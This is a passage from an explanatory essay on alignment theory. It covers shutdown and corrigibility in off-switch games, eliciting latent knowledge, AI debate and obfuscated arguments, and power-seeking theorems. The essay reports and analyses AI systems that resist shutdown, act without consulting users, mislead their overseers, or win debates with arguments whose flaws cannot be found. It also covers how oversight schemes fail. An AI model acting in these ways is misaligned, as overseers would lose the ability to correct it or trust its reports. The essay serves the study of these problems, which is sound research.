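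None of this contradicts the theorem in *The Off-Switch Game*, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human are right. Carey says so, and the original paper had listed errors in the model as future work. Carey's game is therefore not a formally valid counterexample to the theorem, but it is a good counterexample to the hope that a robot built this way needs no separate shutdown mechanism. People want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake, and a guarantee that assumes no mistakes doesn't cover that case.

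An error in the robot's model may also undermine a check on that model. Under one earlier proposal, the robot would obey for a while, test how well its model predicts the human's orders, and obey permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes its own test, and then performs the bad action every time.

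*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate over whether CIRL's treatment of shutdown is a feature or a bug. Resisting shutdown is a feature if the robot knows better than the person giving the order, but a robot with a sign error would also conclude that it knows better. Carey didn't reject CIRL, and thought it feasible to describe within it a system with a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify and that the robot has no incentive to remove.

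### A rational human who knows too little

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, leave the robot's model correct, the human rational and the goal shared. They change only who knows what. In their File Deletion Game, an AI assistant has some code that would delete unwanted files from a user's computer. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern kind, and the user doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both:

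| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. Suppose the assistant always asks first. A user with version 1.0 can't tell whether the code would work or crash the computer, and running it would do harm on average, so they refuse. A user with version 2.0 agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

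The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The user's answers stay the same, but the assistant no longer misses the +3 payoff, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best the two can do, so an assistant that shares the user's goal and acts optimally will sometimes act without consulting a perfectly rational user.

The original theorem holds in a more general form. If the human knows everything the robot knows, the robot can always defer without loss, even if neither of them knows the full state of the world. The original game met this condition. Garber and colleagues refute only the broader claim that uncertainty and a rational human are enough for the robot to defer without loss.

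The obvious repair is to have the assistant say which code it has. The user could then approve exactly the two good combinations, and the payoff would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2 with the assistant always asking. This works whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. But a partial improvement in communication can make the assistant ask less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding a single message to the assistant's vocabulary takes it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

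Giving the human more information can also make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the user knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks before running code. Once the user knows the whole number, the assistant's best policy is to run one kind of code without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, so both gain even though the user has less say.

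That makes it harder to call these cases failures. The assistant bypasses the user because doing so serves the user best. The File Deletion Game is no problem for someone who only wanted robots to act in people's interests, but it is for someone who wanted people to be able to stop the robot, since a user with legacy code never gets the chance to object. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything the user cares about, so a policy that maximizes it can still be undesirable. This connects their result to Carey's, because acting without asking is harmless if the payoff table is right, but the off switch was there in case the table was wrong.

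They also leave open whether their examples arise often in the real world. The file example is plausible, because an assistant that has read a thousand lines of code usually can't convey all of it to a busy user. The games in which one more message nearly ends deference are more contrived, so they are better evidence about which general claims are false than about what would happen in practice.

### Making deference a goal of its own

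Most later researchers no longer expect uncertainty to produce deference, and look for conditions that would ensure it. *Human Control* (2023), which Carey wrote with Tom Everitt, proves that a CIRL agent will shut down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to, under four conditions. The agent must be able to work out the human's values, must control whether it shuts down, and must know what the human has observed. The human must never request an unnecessary shutdown. The assistant in the File Deletion Game fails the third condition because it doesn't know which version the user has.

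A more pessimistic result covers agents in general. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents who meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even to their own detriment. If so, it is less surprising that any one formula for shutdown fails, and a repair probably has to openly give up one of those conditions.

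Nayebi takes that approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, presented in January 2026. A *corrigible* agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi first proves that no single reward function can make an agent fully corrigible in every environment that contains both a way for the agent to tamper with its own reward and disasters that its reward function counts as good. The proof also assumes that tampering yields more than twice as much reward as anything else the agent could do, so the result is narrower than it sounds.

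Nayebi then gives the agent five separate goals, in order of priority: wait for the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, have little impact, and do its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait. In the single-round game of Garber and colleagues, with messages added, every optimal policy has the agent wait for approval whenever it can.

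In the File Deletion Game, such an assistant would always ask. Always asking would reduce the expected payoff from 7/4 to 1 if the assistant couldn't say which code it had. If it could truthfully report the code, the payoff would be 2. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are independent in general, so an agent can have either without the other. Guaranteeing a benefit requires further assumptions, including that the human switches the agent off whenever they expect its action to do more harm than shutting it down.

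The low-impact goal modifies AUP by comparing the expected values of chosen features of the world, such as whether the off switch could still be pressed, with what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Because it doesn't measure what the agent could achieve, it avoids Armstrong's objection that the agent can lower its penalty by limiting its own abilities. But the agent would incur no penalty for building a helper unless doing so changed the expected value of one of the chosen features. Nayebi gives a further theorem for agents that create other agents over many rounds, the situation Armstrong exploited.

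In the terms of the previous section, Nayebi's main repair is lemma-incorporation, since the designers now build in deference instead of deriving it. This is reasonable if the aim is to make a robot that defers, because people had good reasons to want an off switch long before anyone found a counterexample to the off-switch game. It would be close to cheating if the aim were to explain why a helpful robot would defer.

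Nayebi also covers some of Carey's faulty robots by proving that the probability of a safety failure is at most a constant times the error in the agent's goals and planning. A sign error in the task reward, the kind Carey described, changes the agent's total utility very little if the task has a small enough weight, so this bound can stay low. But a sign error in the deference goal is so large that the bound exceeds 4, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The designers still have to get that one goal right, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to train a system that has it.

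## Does an unlikely counterexample count?

A programmer's sign error is enough to produce Carey's faulty robot. Other counterexamples also describe real failures of the intended scheme, but only in circumstances that may never arise, such as when an AI system happens to reason in one particular way. An engineer would usually ask how likely those circumstances are, but some alignment researchers would reject the scheme regardless.

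### The search for a failure story

Paul Christiano, who proposed ALBA, defends the stricter standard in *My research methodology*. He calls an AI system *egregiously misaligned* if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He proposes a training method and then looks for a plausible story in which it produces such a system. The story only has to be consistent with what he knows about the world, and he doesn't estimate how probable it is. If he finds one, he revises or replaces the method and searches again. He also rejects methods that cost too much to compete with unsafe ones.

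The claim he hopes to establish has this form:

There is a scheme S such that, for every plausible world W, S works in W.

A failure story describes a plausible world in which a particular scheme fails. It refutes that scheme, but another may still work in every plausible world. To refute the claim that some scheme does, a critic would need to show that each scheme fails in at least one plausible world. A single world in which every scheme fails would be enough, and Christiano would count finding such a hard case as a kind of success.

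Swapping the order gives the weaker claim that for every plausible world W, there is a scheme that works in W. That would be enough if developers could tell which world they were in before choosing a scheme, but Christiano wants a scheme they could choose without knowing this.

### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) apply the method to an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system includes a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people.

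Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look fine, but the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted the footage correctly. The problem is how to get that information out of the predictor.

The simplest proposal is to add a *reporter* that answers questions about the predictor's scenes, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on scenes they understand completely, such as ones where a weak AI operates the vault, so any tampering is obvious. The hope is that if the reporter learns to answer honestly about these simple scenes, it will also answer honestly about scenes people can't follow.

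For their counterexample, Christiano and his co-authors suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which arrows and probabilities show how some depend on others. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while a person's might include "where the diamond is". Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* looks up the predictor's variables and translates them into the person's. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that.

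| Scene | Used in training? | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A perfect fake replaces it | No | No | Yes |

The honest reporter and the human simulator both get perfect scores in training, so the training data don't favor the honest one. If people label some scenes wrongly, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes.

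Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a real predictor would be much messier than a Bayes net. But they hold that the proposal must not fail if the predictor does work like one, "regardless of how likely that is". However, they only count it as a failure if the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a straightforward question that it understands, when the predictor knows better, so borderline cases of "tampering" don't count.

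The next proposal is to improve the training data. In one version, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and supplies the correct answers. A reporter that imitates the watcher would now score badly. But a reporter that imitates a watcher who checks for every trick a person could think of would score well and still miss the tricks that no person could think of.

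The counterexample shows that the training data can't separate the two reporters, and this would also be true of many predictors that aren't Bayes nets. It doesn't show that training would produce the human simulator, so in Godefroid's terms that step is a may transition, not a must transition. A may transition is enough to reject the proposal for someone who wants a guarantee. Someone who wants to know whether the proposal would usually work can test whether training produces the human simulator.

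### How strange can a plausible story be?

The meaning of "works" is fairly clear in the diamond example, so the dispute is about what counts as "plausible". One of Christiano's own stories shows how hard that word is to apply. He was testing a method that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and use to make predictions. In his story, the best model describes everything in terms of atoms and reads its predictions from a simulation, so it never needs a concept like "diamond", and people can't ask it about diamonds.

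The story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that computer. Christiano repaired it by noting that the model could reason partly in shortcuts and still use concepts alien to people, so the original difficulty would remain. A critic can therefore repair a counterexample much as designers repair a scheme, and the same questions apply to the repair. This one seems fair, since the objection never depended on simulating every atom.

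Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the method but asked when a story is compelling enough to send the designer back to work. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until proven implausible. Shah pointed out that one story seems to fit every scheme: nobody can fully control what a network learns, so it will do something terrible in some situation that nobody considered. Christiano wants a more specific story that explains what the network learned, why that did well in training and why it leads to disaster in the new situation. He keeps adding details until the story proves implausible or he is convinced that someone could fill in the rest.

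Christiano agreed that deciding when to stop takes discretion. Shah didn't yet feel able to reproduce Christiano's judgements, but presented this as a personal limit more than a criticism of the method. Relying on discretion is still a weakness in a method for refuting schemes, because two careful people can reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. This weakness matters less if the designers state what they are ruling out instead of just calling a counterexample silly, because experimenters can investigate a claim such as "the reporter is honest provided that the predictor uses roughly human concepts".

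### Why prepare for the worst case?

One reason for the strict standard is that optimization finds rare cases. Suppose one in a million of the quiz system's possible answers contains a false warning that raises the answer's score. A designer who reads 100 answers at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing such a warning. A system that generates ten million answers at random and picks the one with the highest score will almost certainly find one.

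This argument is strong for rare actions, but it applies much less to rare worlds. The quiz system searches through answers, but nothing searches through possible predictors for one that reasons in a Bayes net. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account of work at the group that published the diamond report, makes a similar distinction. Researchers can safely use samples to learn what users tend to ask, because nothing has optimized the world to mislead them. They can't trust samples of a model's behaviour in the same way, because training has optimized the model to look good and may have optimized it to fool them. An unlikely counterexample therefore deserves more weight if some part of the scheme selects for it.

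Another argument for the strict standard is that simple, extreme cases are easier to think about. Inventing one failure story is often quicker than predicting how a real network will behave. Christiano adds that capable networks probably do some of the simple kinds of reasoning in his stories, so he would be sceptical of a scheme that can't handle them.

The objection to counting unlikely counterexamples is that a real network is a messy mix of overlapping heuristics and may never become anything as clean as a human simulator. A researcher who rejects schemes because of toy cases may therefore reject one that would have worked. A scheme that survives every toy case may also fail on a real network. Christiano accepts this second risk, and expects that even after a theoretical success, the practical work would be orders of magnitude larger.

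The strict standard also appeals to people who think one method may have to cover systems nobody has seen yet. Christiano and his co-authors fear that a method which works for AI systems of human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They want one that works no matter how far developers scale their models or what the models learn.

Such a method may not exist. Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story, and says that many people consider the task impossible. If every scheme fails the test, the test can't help anyone choose between them. Developers can also examine each model before building a larger one, which gives them some evidence about which failure stories are true. How much this helps depends mainly on whether problems appear gradually, while the models are still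 weak enough for people to correct.

Computer security has similar standards, because attackers look for every hole. Some machine-learning researchers think this mindset suits their field badly. Trained networks often work well despite noisy data and approximations that no cryptographer would accept, and no outside attacker steers the training towards the worst result. The usual reply is that a misaligned system could itself be the attacker. But the two sides disagree about whether training produces such a system, so people who give this reply can't take that for granted. Christiano also has doubts about the comparison with security, because much of alignment consists of not creating an adversary.

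The Alignment Research Center now hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, without waiting for one to occur in tests, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. A far-fetched failure would then count in proportion to its probability instead of ruling the model out. But a worst case has already shaped this plan. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, examining the finished network would be hopeless. The group therefore wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms, though it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use such structure.

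### Debate between AI systems

A failure that sounded unlikely turned out to be easy to produce in debate, a scheme for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue about a question and a person decides who wins. The scheme rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

"AI Safety via Debate" replaces the human judge in its formal result with a *polynomial-time* algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. The theorem says that for every problem in a much larger class, PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the correct answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with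 a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can supervise strong debaters. There are 78,498 primes below a million, 41,538 of them in the lower half. If Alice claims that there are 78,499, she has to lie about at least one half. Bob points out which one, she splits it in two, and after about 20 rounds of this they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add up the counts and check whether that number is prime.

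Bob can do this only if he knows which half contains the lie. In the formal model he always knows, because the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and acknowledge that their model assumes both this unlimited power and judges who make no errors.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, published in 2020, describes experiments in which people played all three roles and debated physics questions. The researchers found ways to deal with evasive and ambiguous debaters, but not with what they call *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments that must contain a mistake somewhere, although neither debater can tell where. A dishonest debater can often build one.

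The dishonest debater's method is fairly simple. They pick a claim that would support the false answer and has about a 50% chance of being true even though the answer is false, and they repeat this many times. Several of the claims are then probably false, but the debater doesn't know which ones, so they can't give the mistake away under questioning.

Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one mistake. If the judge checks one step at random, the argument passes 99.9% of the time, while an honest argument of the same length always passes. To have a 95% chance of finding the mistake, the judge would have to check 950 steps. The judge can't rely on the honest debater's claim that some unknown step is wrong, because a dishonest debater can make the same claim about a sound argument.

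This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the mistake. The intended scheme still failed, because it was meant for debaters with limited power.

Barnes and Christiano note that Irving and others had raised the general problem in 2018, which arises because on some questions no real debater can play optimally. The clearest example of such a question is exotic. Mathematicians knew that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, was composite, but nobody knew its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and nobody could say which claim was false. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring.

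They were worried because they seemed able to construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and these arguments looked much like honest ones. Their report gives examples rather than a failure rate, and AI debaters may differ from people. But the examples still show that the failure doesn't depend on cryptography.

### The repairs to debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version of its protocol, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check, Bob points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob needs only polynomial time to go through the argument, so he can win even against an Alice with unlimited computing power.

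The protocol also allows for human judges who don't always give the same answer, provided that the argument isn't too sensitive to small changes in their answers. A number K measures this sensitivity. If K is 5 and the probability of each human answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than five points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so for an argument of 10,000 steps, the protocol saves much work only if K is well below 100.

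The researchers proved this version in Lean, mainly to learn how to use it. The proof still relies on the most restrictive assumption, that Alice can write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version that people can check is far too long to produce. Debaters would then have to explore only part of the long version, which would make obfuscated arguments a problem again.

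Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to partial exploration but give Bob an easier task. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward depends on how far off his estimate was.

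Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she argues for that subclaim in the same way, the next error is about 0.01. She gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

Bob could also use low estimates to defeat a sound argument, so the protocol works for an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*. This means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing, where ρ is a modest number. For example, suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug and the conclusion follows the majority. The conclusion changes only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, or about one in four, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies support the drug, an error in any one of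 them could change the conclusion, and ρ is 50.

If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. That makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The loss of usefulness is acceptable for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, but it is large for a long proof in which every step matters.

The repair later had to be corrected. According to a footnote in the July 2026 version, the main theorem of an earlier preprint had an error caused by its definition of stability. The old definition used conditional probabilities, while the new one bounds the probability that each subclaim, taken by itself, is wrong. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

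The corrected theorem limits how much a dishonest Alice can gain *on average* over many questions, so she might still win with a lie on a rare one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), by the same three people and a fourth researcher, closes this gap. It lets Bob either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to debate further.

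If Alice claims that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug when most don't, she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of catching the lie. If the debate goes three levels deep, with the same odds at each level, his chance is about 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 300 times would expose the lie about 99% of the time, whereas checking every subclaim could mean checking nearly a million. The guarantee holds for each individual question, so here even an unlikely counterexample would count.

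Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which can be queried but not inspected. Debate protocols that handle more sensitive arguments will have to drop that assumption, which all the earlier theory relies on.

These theorems mostly leave open whether debaters can learn to play well and what happens if the judge is sometimes wrong. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from the verdicts. For any constant d greater than 1, it shows that there are problems where the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but where every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to d × k if the judge errs in k rounds. Ignoring constant factors, with d = 20, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave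 the debaters wrong 20% of the time. This is another worst-case result, so the judge's errors may cause fewer mistakes on ordinary questions.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, raise the separate worry that even if every verdict is correct, debaters may serve their own purposes by choosing which true statements to make and in what order. Other theoretical work still uses the original idealization. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge needs to look at very little of a debate, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments.

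Experiments give some reason for optimism about ordinary cases. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate makes models less likely to exploit flaws in feedback from another AI system. It leaves for future work the "fuzzy" tasks without automatic scoring, where people need help most. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were better than weak AI judges at abandoning their mistaken beliefs. These results are a good reason to keep working on debate, but they can't rule out obfuscated arguments from a debater trained much harder to win.

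### A contrived counterexample in cryptography

Cryptographers have argued for decades about a counterexample that looked artificial. Many of their schemes use a hash function, a program that turns any input into a short, random-looking string. They often prove such a scheme secure by treating the hash function as a *random oracle*, which gives a truly random answer to each new input and has no code to read. They then build the scheme with a real hash function and hope that the proof is still good evidence of security.

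In 1998 Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. Roughly, such a scheme reveals its secret to anyone who supplies a short program that predicts the hash function's outputs. A real hash function's own code is such a program, but none exists for a random oracle. The result refuted the general claim that security with a random oracle implies security in practice. But nobody would design such a scheme except to prove this point, and cryptographers kept using the random oracle method.

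In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov made a failure of this kind practical. They attacked a standard type of proof system, which lets people check a program's output without running the program. The system uses a hash function in place of random questions from a verifier. They contrived a program that itself computes the hash function, which let them produce a proof of a false output that the system would accept.

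One case can show that a contrived counterexample sometimes points to a practical weakness, even 27 years later, but not how often that happens. People are also more likely to remember the contrived counterexamples that turned out to matter in practice than those that never did. The extreme probabilities in the natural latents counterexample, for instance, have so far mattered only to the theory.

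The case also fits the distinction between rare actions and rare worlds. A program that computes the system's own hash function would almost never turn up by accident, but an attacker who can choose the program can write one. Where attackers have no such choice, the random oracle method has a good record. A cryptographer who gave up the method in 1998 would have avoided this attack, but would also have lost many schemes that people still use safely.

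## Do power-seeking theorems apply to trained systems?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments an optimal agent would avoid shutdown under most of the reward functions it might have. The result was meant to stop designers from dismissing this kind of failure as unlikely. The main critics accept the proof but doubt that it reveals much about the systems people actually train.

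The scheme being challenged is to give the agent a goal and keep an off switch in case the goal is wrong. Its designers could accept the risk if only a few strange goals led an agent to resist shutdown, so it matters how many goals do.

### How the theorem counts

Suppose a robot starts in a hallway with two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a workshop, and from there the robot can enter room A, B or C, where it stays for good. A reward function gives each of these places a number. The robot maximizes its average reward over an endless run, so only the reward of the place where it ends up matters.

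If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero, and each of the four endings is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore the best ending with probability 1/4, and avoiding it is optimal with probability 3/4.

The theorem starts from any reward function, without random draws, and covers every way of shuffling its numbers among the states. The resulting reward functions make up the original function's *orbit*. Say the four endings have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0. Of the 24 ways to arrange these numbers, six put the 10 on shutdown, and in the other 18 the robot avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues also shuffle the rewards of places like the hallway and the workshop, but this doesn't change the proportion here.

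"Most" has a precise meaning in the paper. Let X and Y be two sets of long-run behaviours, where a behaviour is the share of its time that the agent spends in each state. X is optimal for most reward functions, compared with Y, if the following holds for *every* reward function R:

(members of R's orbit that make something in X optimal but nothing in Y) ≥ (members that make something in Y optimal but nothing in X)

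This allows an even split, so it is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most". But it has to hold in every orbit, so designers can't avoid it by choosing unusual numbers.

The theorem has two conditions. First, X must *contain a copy* of Y, which means that swapping some pairs of states turns every member of Y into a member of X. Second, the agent's other "worthwhile" behaviours, meaning those that are strictly best for some reward function, must not use any state that X or Y uses. If both conditions hold, X is optimal for most reward functions, compared with Y. If X also contains a worthwhile behaviour outside the copy, the same claim with X and Y exchanged is false.

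In the example, Y is "end in shutdown" and X is "end in A, B or C". Swapping shutdown with room A turns Y into a member of X, so X contains a copy of Y. The same swap shows why the theorem is true. If an arrangement of rewards favours shutdown, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and room A gives one that favours room A. Different arrangements remain different after the exchange, so at least as many arrangements favour X as favour shutdown.

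People often shorten the theorem to "the side with more options wins", and that version has a counterexample. Suppose one door leads to an apple. Behind the other are two machines, and the robot may use one of them. One machine gives a banana 70% of the time and a cherry 30% of the time, and the other does the reverse. The second door offers more options. But suppose the rewards for the three fruits are 10, 9 and 0 in some order:

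| Reward for the apple | Best average reward from a machine | Better door |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 0 = 6.3 | Apple |
| 9 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | Apple |
| 0 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 | Machines |

The apple wins in two thirds of the arrangements. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no swap of fruits can turn a guaranteed apple into a 70:30 gamble, so the second door doesn't contain a copy of the first. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to meet.

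The probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal also depends on how much the robot discounts later rewards. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and are discounted by a factor γ per step, that probability is 1/2 + γ/4. At γ = 0, only the next step counts, so the robot is choosing between shutdown and the workshop, and the probability is 50%. At γ = 0.9 it rises to 72.5%.

### Three premises between the theorem and the off switch

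Turner and colleagues apply their result to the video game Pac-Man. In one position the player dies by going left, but can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going another way. For most reward functions, a patient optimal player doesn't go left, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's score. They conclude that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to gather resources to the detriment of everyone else.

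To get from there to a warning about a real AI system, one has to add three premises:

- Trained systems behave enough like optimal policies.
- Training spreads goals over the possibilities roughly as shuffling spreads rewards.
- Keeping options open amounts to seeking power over people.

The paper is fairly open about all of these limitations. It says that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though it predicts that its key conclusions will generalize. It also says that designers are more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, and that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

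### Are trained systems like optimal policies?

A model built on optimal agents is usually neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation of a trained system, so the theorem doesn't automatically carry over. Turner later called optimal policies a misleading frame for alignment. Turner argues that in current training methods, reward mainly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. It doesn't follow that the trained network has reward as its goal or would act to maximize it.

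*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a good reply to the narrower complaint that real agents aren't optimal. It replaces the assumption of optimality with *retargetability*. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

A robot that settles for a good enough ending shows why this is enough. Suppose it picks at random among the endings worth at least 4. With rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0, it chooses between the 10 and the 5. Shutdown is one of these two in half of the arrangements, and the robot then picks it half the time. Averaged over all arrangements, it shuts down with probability 1/4, just like the optimal robot. A robot that always picks the lowest reward also shuts down with probability 1/4. All three robots choose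 by reward, and three of the four endings to which a reward can be assigned are rooms.

The later theorem also gives a stronger bound. If n different swaps each redirect the agent away from shutdown, and their results never coincide, then at least n times as many members of each orbit favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. In the example, n is 3, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6.

So the objection that no real system is optimal doesn't defeat the argument. But the designers wanted a robot that shuts down on request whatever its rewards are. Such a robot is not retargetable in the relevant way, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The designers could test whether their training method would produce one by training many small agents on shuffled rewards, keeping the shutdown training the same, and counting how many still accept shutdown.

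The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection to the model, the "wise fool problem", which is one of five challenges in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The argument requires an agent clever enough to overpower humanity, but the agent is modeled as a simple reinforcement learner that attaches a number to each state. A more sophisticated agent could weigh reasons for and against shutdown. But cleverness alone doesn't make an agent less retargetable, since a clever agent with a different goal would weigh the reasons differently. The challenge has more force against representing shutdown as one state among many, because the count depends on that choice.

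### Are goals spread like shuffled rewards?

The theorem counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Thorstad calls this equal weighting "designer neutrality" and objects that people want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make. Because the theorem describes what would happen if designers used no judgement, it mainly shows that they should use judgement when choosing rewards.

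Thorstad (2026) gives an example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. A man can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that the first man could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of ways to arrange the values so that he prefers a crime, but it hardly changes the chance that he will commit one.

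Ordinary machine learning supports this objection. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 addition problems, out of the 100 million possible problems with numbers of up to four digits. Almost every function that gets those 992 right is wrong about nearly all the others. If every such function were equally likely, the network would almost certainly have failed on new problems, yet it generalized to them. Training is more likely to produce some functions than others, so a count that treats them as equally likely can be very misleading. Turner now accepts this criticism of counting arguments and regrets spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems.

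The analogy shows that counting is a poor way to predict what training produces, but it doesn't show that training will produce goals compatible with shutdown. Networks learn addition partly because it is a simple rule that fits the examples. Nobody has shown that "let people switch you off" is the simple rule that fits an assistant's training.

#### Counting sheep

Another of Thorstad's challenges is that a threat should be durable, meaning that designers can't easily fix it. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave.

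In the hallway example, suppose Dreamland has 12 states in which the robot can stay. Then there are 15 possible endings, and three of them are rooms. The robot avoids Dreamland with probability 3/15, or 1/5, whereas it avoided shutdown with probability 3/4. The robot is as harmless to people in Dreamland as it was when switched off.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, and value them about as much as shutdown, then the number of states is a poor predictor of what agents will do.

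The second answer is surely right. A defender could reply that rooms A, B and C stand for real differences, such as whether the agent cures a disease or makes paperclips, and that a sensible count would group states by the differences that goals are likely to depend on. That seems reasonable, but grouping states this way requires some knowledge of which goals are likely, and the theorem was attractive because it required none.

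#### Goals that survive training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) give the best formal answer to the complaint about designers, because they count only the goals that are consistent with training. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training equally well. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

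Krakovna and Kramar define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's actions were optimal in the states it visited during training. They assume that the agent's actual goal is a random member of this set. Then they put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on:

1. The agent never visited the new states in training, so shuffling their rewards can't make a goal incompatible with training.
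2. Suppose a goal makes shutdown optimal. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the agent can reach and keep returning to.
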